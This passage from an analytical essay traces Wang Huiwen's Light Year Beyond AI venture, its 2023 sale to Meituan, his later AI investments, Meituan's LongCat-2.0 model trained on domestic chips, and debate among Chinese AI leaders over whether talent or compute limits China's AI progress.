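OneFlow lost 22.7 million yuan in 2021 and 19.2 million yuan (about $2.7 million) in 2022, and its net assets at the end of 2022 were less than 570,000 yuan (about $80,000). Yet TMTPost reports that the company's estimated value was 500 million yuan (close to $70 million). Nearly all of that value must have been in its engineers and their software. The purchase is the best evidence that Wang meant what he told Caixin about talent, since he spent a substantial sum on a team with almost nothing else to sell. It offers little evidence about AGI, because such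 a framework is equally useful for training a customer-service bot and for research on general intelligence.

Wang also gave up his weighted voting rights, the extra votes attached to certain shares, when he moved to a non-executive seat on Meituan's board in March. Meituan's *Re-designation of Director* (2023) gives the reason as more time for "his other commercial and personal affairs". He had been away from daily management for over two years, so he may have sacrificed little, but it was still a bigger commitment than a post on WeChat.

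### The resignation and the sale

On June 25, 2023, Meituan announced that Wang would leave its board the next day. Meituan's *Resignation of a Non-Executive Director and an Authorized Representative* (2023) cites "personal health reasons" and states that he had no disagreement with Meituan. The decision seems to have been sudden, since Meituan had to withdraw a proposal it had sent shareholders on June 8 to re-elect him at the annual meeting on June 30. Li, citing the technology outlet GeekPark, reports that Wang told his team and investors about his health and approached Tencent, ByteDance, Meituan and Kuaishou to find a solution for his company.

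Meituan agreed to buy Light Year Beyond on June 29. It paid $233,673,600 in cash and took on 366,924,000 yuan (about $51 million) of convertible bonds, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. It also paid Wang one yuan for the Chinese half of the business. Press totals differ slightly because the deal combined dollar and yuan amounts. KrASIA, for example, reported 2.065 billion yuan, or $290 million.

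In the deal, Wang Xing got back the $5 million he had invested, and HongShan, formerly Sequoia China, got back its $28 million. Wang Huiwen's holding company received nothing for its 76.72% stake. HongShan's head, Neil Shen, also sat on Meituan's board, and he and Wang Xing abstained from the board's vote on the purchase.

It is less clear whether Wang lost his own $50 million. The money was probably still in the company's accounts, in which case he gave it up. But Meituan stated in the filing that Wang had incurred no acquisition cost for his shares "as he is the founder". He may have put the money in without buying shares with it.

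The Hong Kong financial site Finet (2023) pointed out that the company's net cash roughly equalled the price, so Meituan was getting the business for almost nothing. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in May, a month before the June sale. The sale price is a poor guide to what the technology was worth, because the parties based it on the company's cash, Wang Huiwen was ill, and an old friend of his ran Meituan.

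Meituan justified the purchase by calling Light Year Beyond a "leading AGI innovator" dedicated to "the realization and universal access of AGI in China". The filing defines AGI only as "artificial general intelligence", which doesn't clarify what Wang meant by the term.

Wang's illness ended Light Year Beyond about four months after the company took its new form, before anyone could test his plan. The company is not known to have trained a bad model, lost its researchers to rivals or failed to find chips, any of which would count against him. Its $1 billion valuation and good team do not show that he would have succeeded, either.

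The sale shows how much the company depended on him. If his role had been only the one he described in February, a team led by Yuan, with nearly all of the company's cash unspent, should have been able to continue, but the investors took their money back. Evidently they had invested because of Wang's ability to recruit and organize people, or they preferred a certain refund to a riskier company.

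Other companies are better evidence of whether a Chinese start-up could do what Wang Huiwen proposed. Zhipu, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its market value peaked at HK$650 billion (about $83 billion), according to Wang Xiaojuan's *美团王兴再谈AI投资 称不超财务能力盲目投入* (2026), an article on Meituan's AI spending. Going by Wei Zhe's argument about search and e-commerce, no one would have expected a start-up to become so valuable alongside the technology giants. But Zhipu began in 2019, four years before Wang Huiwen did.

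The slogan "China's OpenAI" fared less well. By late 2024, six leading start-ups, including Zhipu, Baichuan and Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI, had moved from building a Chinese equivalent of OpenAI to developing applications, according to KrASIA. The field also shrank, as Wei had predicted. Exhibitors at a Shanghai AI conference showed more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer a year later, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026).

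### Wang's AI work after 2023

Yuan started another company, SiliconFlow, in August 2023, less than two months after the sale, with Wang as an adviser and angel investor. It runs AI models for other developers. (KrASIA calls the company SiliconCloud, which is the name of its service.) Wang still backed the same engineer after losing his own company and while recovering from an illness. This supports the idea that he was serious about talent, though it is evidence from only one engineer.

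In April 2024 Wang Xing said that his friend Wang Huiwen had recovered and would return to Meituan as an adviser. By late that year a team called GN06 reported directly to Wang Huiwen and worked separately from Meituan's existing large-model and AI teams. The team's main product was Wow, an app in which users create AI companions with their own personalities and voices. Wang Huiwen personally interviewed candidates for product and operations jobs.

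GN06 had little in common with Wang's plan of February 2023. He had wanted only research and development staff then, but now he was hiring people to design and run a consumer product. The team's job advertisements listed North America as a priority market, which was odd given that he had wanted to build a company for China. He may have changed his mind about where the opportunity lay, but it is at least as likely that he was doing the work he knew best, at a company where others were already building the models.

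Wang has also reportedly invested in Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. In February 2026 he put out a call for start-ups working on agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Both moves fit an investor who thinks AI is important and wants a share in several parts of it, and neither required him to build a leading model himself.

The team Wang Huiwen founded to build China's answer to OpenAI still uses the name Light Year Beyond at Meituan. On June 9, 2026, it launched Tabbit 1.0, a web browser with a built-in agent that works across websites and programs. Wang Xiaojuan reports that the agent's success rate rose from 53.1% in the March public test to 91.8%. The basic version is free, and a professional one costs 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) a week. Tabbit can use Meituan's own LongCat model and models from Wang Huiwen's former competitors DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot.

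There is no firm evidence that LongCat came out of Light Year Beyond's work, although Meituan said it was buying the company for its AGI technology and talent. Wang Xing told investors on May 25, 2023, a month before the purchase, that Meituan was already developing its own model but had nothing to show yet. Some of Wang Huiwen's recruits may have joined that work later, but Yuan, their best-known engineer, had left by August.

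### LongCat-2.0 and Chinese chips

LongCat-2.0 still helps in judging Wang's claims, whoever built it. Meituan announced the model in June 2026 and made it available for anyone to download in July. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion of them for each token, or piece of text, because it is divided into many specialized sections and activates a few at a time. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, according to *LongCat-2.0*, the technical description published with the model. By a common rule of thumb (six calculations per active parameter per token), training took about 10²⁵ calculations, some thirty times as many as for GPT-3.

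Meituan did all of this on Chinese chips. China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026), citing Caixin, describes a cluster of 50,000 domestic processors, and TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* attributes a figure of more than 50,000 to Meituan. The technical description puts the training at "millions of accelerator-days". Two million accelerator-days would take 40 days on 50,000 chips. Meituan also reports that it never had to restart from an earlier saved version of the model, which is impressive for a run of that length on hardware with a reputation for instability.

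In June 2023 Zhang Xin said that nobody could train a large model on the domestic chips then for sale. Three years later Meituan trained a large model, LongCat-2.0, on domestic chips, and it competed with leading American models of the time. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, it scored 59.5%, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA-diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it scored 88.9%, against 93.6% for GPT-5.5 and 92.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. American companies have released stronger models since.

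This is good evidence for Wang's view of talent, although good engineers could work around the export controls only at a company that could afford a great deal of hardware. Meituan's engineers got a competitive model out of inferior chips, using skills close to those OneFlow had sold. But they also needed 50,000 chips. At $12,000 each, roughly the price that Zhang's 2023 estimate implied for Nvidia's, the chips would have cost $600 million, about twice what Wang and his investors had raised in total.

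Meituan is much richer than Wang Huiwen's company was, but its goal is more modest than his was in 2023, and it has set limits on its AI spending. Wang Xing told shareholders in June 2026 that Meituan would not invest in AI beyond its financial means. On a call in August, he said that it would not become a "Token factory", meaning a business that sells model output in bulk, and that its models would support its main business (National Business Daily, *美团王兴：AI模型和产品将用于支持主业发展，不会成为“Token工厂”*, 2026).

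### Talent, compute and the gap in 2026

The most direct challenge to Wang's claim comes from remarks attributed to Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. In July 2026 a transcript of his four-hour meeting with investors circulated in China, though neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. In the version on the financial site Gelonghui, Liang says that the only gap with the United States is in resources, above all chips, and that talent is not the bottleneck. He says China has plenty of able people, and that whether a good researcher stays or goes abroad is largely a matter of chance.

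The transcript also attributes the talent gap to compute, because researchers learn by running experiments and those with fewer chips run fewer experiments. If this is right, Wang's contrast between talent and capital is partly false, because buying chips also helps a company train its researchers.

In the transcript, Liang puts the largest current models at about 800 billion active parameters and China's largest in the tens of billions, which matches LongCat-2.0's 48 billion. He says a company would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's newest ones to train a model of the larger size, not counting chips for research. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's older H-series chips. Liang had just raised money and planned to spend as much of it as he could on chips, so he had a reason to stress their importance.

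In the same transcript, however, Liang calls the stability of his team DeepSeek's only core interest. He was sure that the company would reach AGI sooner or later if nobody left, and that money and resources were not the problem. The two positions are compatible because he was answering different questions. Chinese companies compete with one another for a small number of experienced researchers, and losing them can ruin a company. American companies have far more chips than all of them. Wang's claim holds up for a new Chinese company trying to hire those researchers, but it looks much weaker as an explanation of why China was behind the United States.

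Other Chinese AI leaders compared China with the United States at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, warned that the gap with American models might be widening, because China's successes with open models made it easy to forget that most American models were closed. Lin Junyang, who led the work on Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much compute. He said American labs put much of their compute into next-generation research, while his team used most of its own just to serve customers. He gave China a 20% chance of having the world's leading AI company in three to five years and called that estimate optimistic.

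Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, thought the chance was quite high. He agreed that chip production was a bottleneck but worried more about people's willingness to take risks. He thought China had many strong researchers who could quickly reproduce and improve something once others had shown that it worked, but too few who would spend years on a problem that might have no solution. So Yao, unlike Liang, saw a problem with talent, though not a shortage of able people. A founder could do something about that problem by giving researchers money and time without demanding a product, which is close to what Wang offered in February 2023.

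By August 2026, according to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese laboratories were treating the compute shortage as something to manage, no longer as a crisis. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Most training of the leading models still relied on Nvidia-class hardware, which Chinese companies accessed through partners abroad. LongCat-2.0 was an exception. Those who used domestic chips had to spend engineers' time adapting their models to each new kind of hardware.
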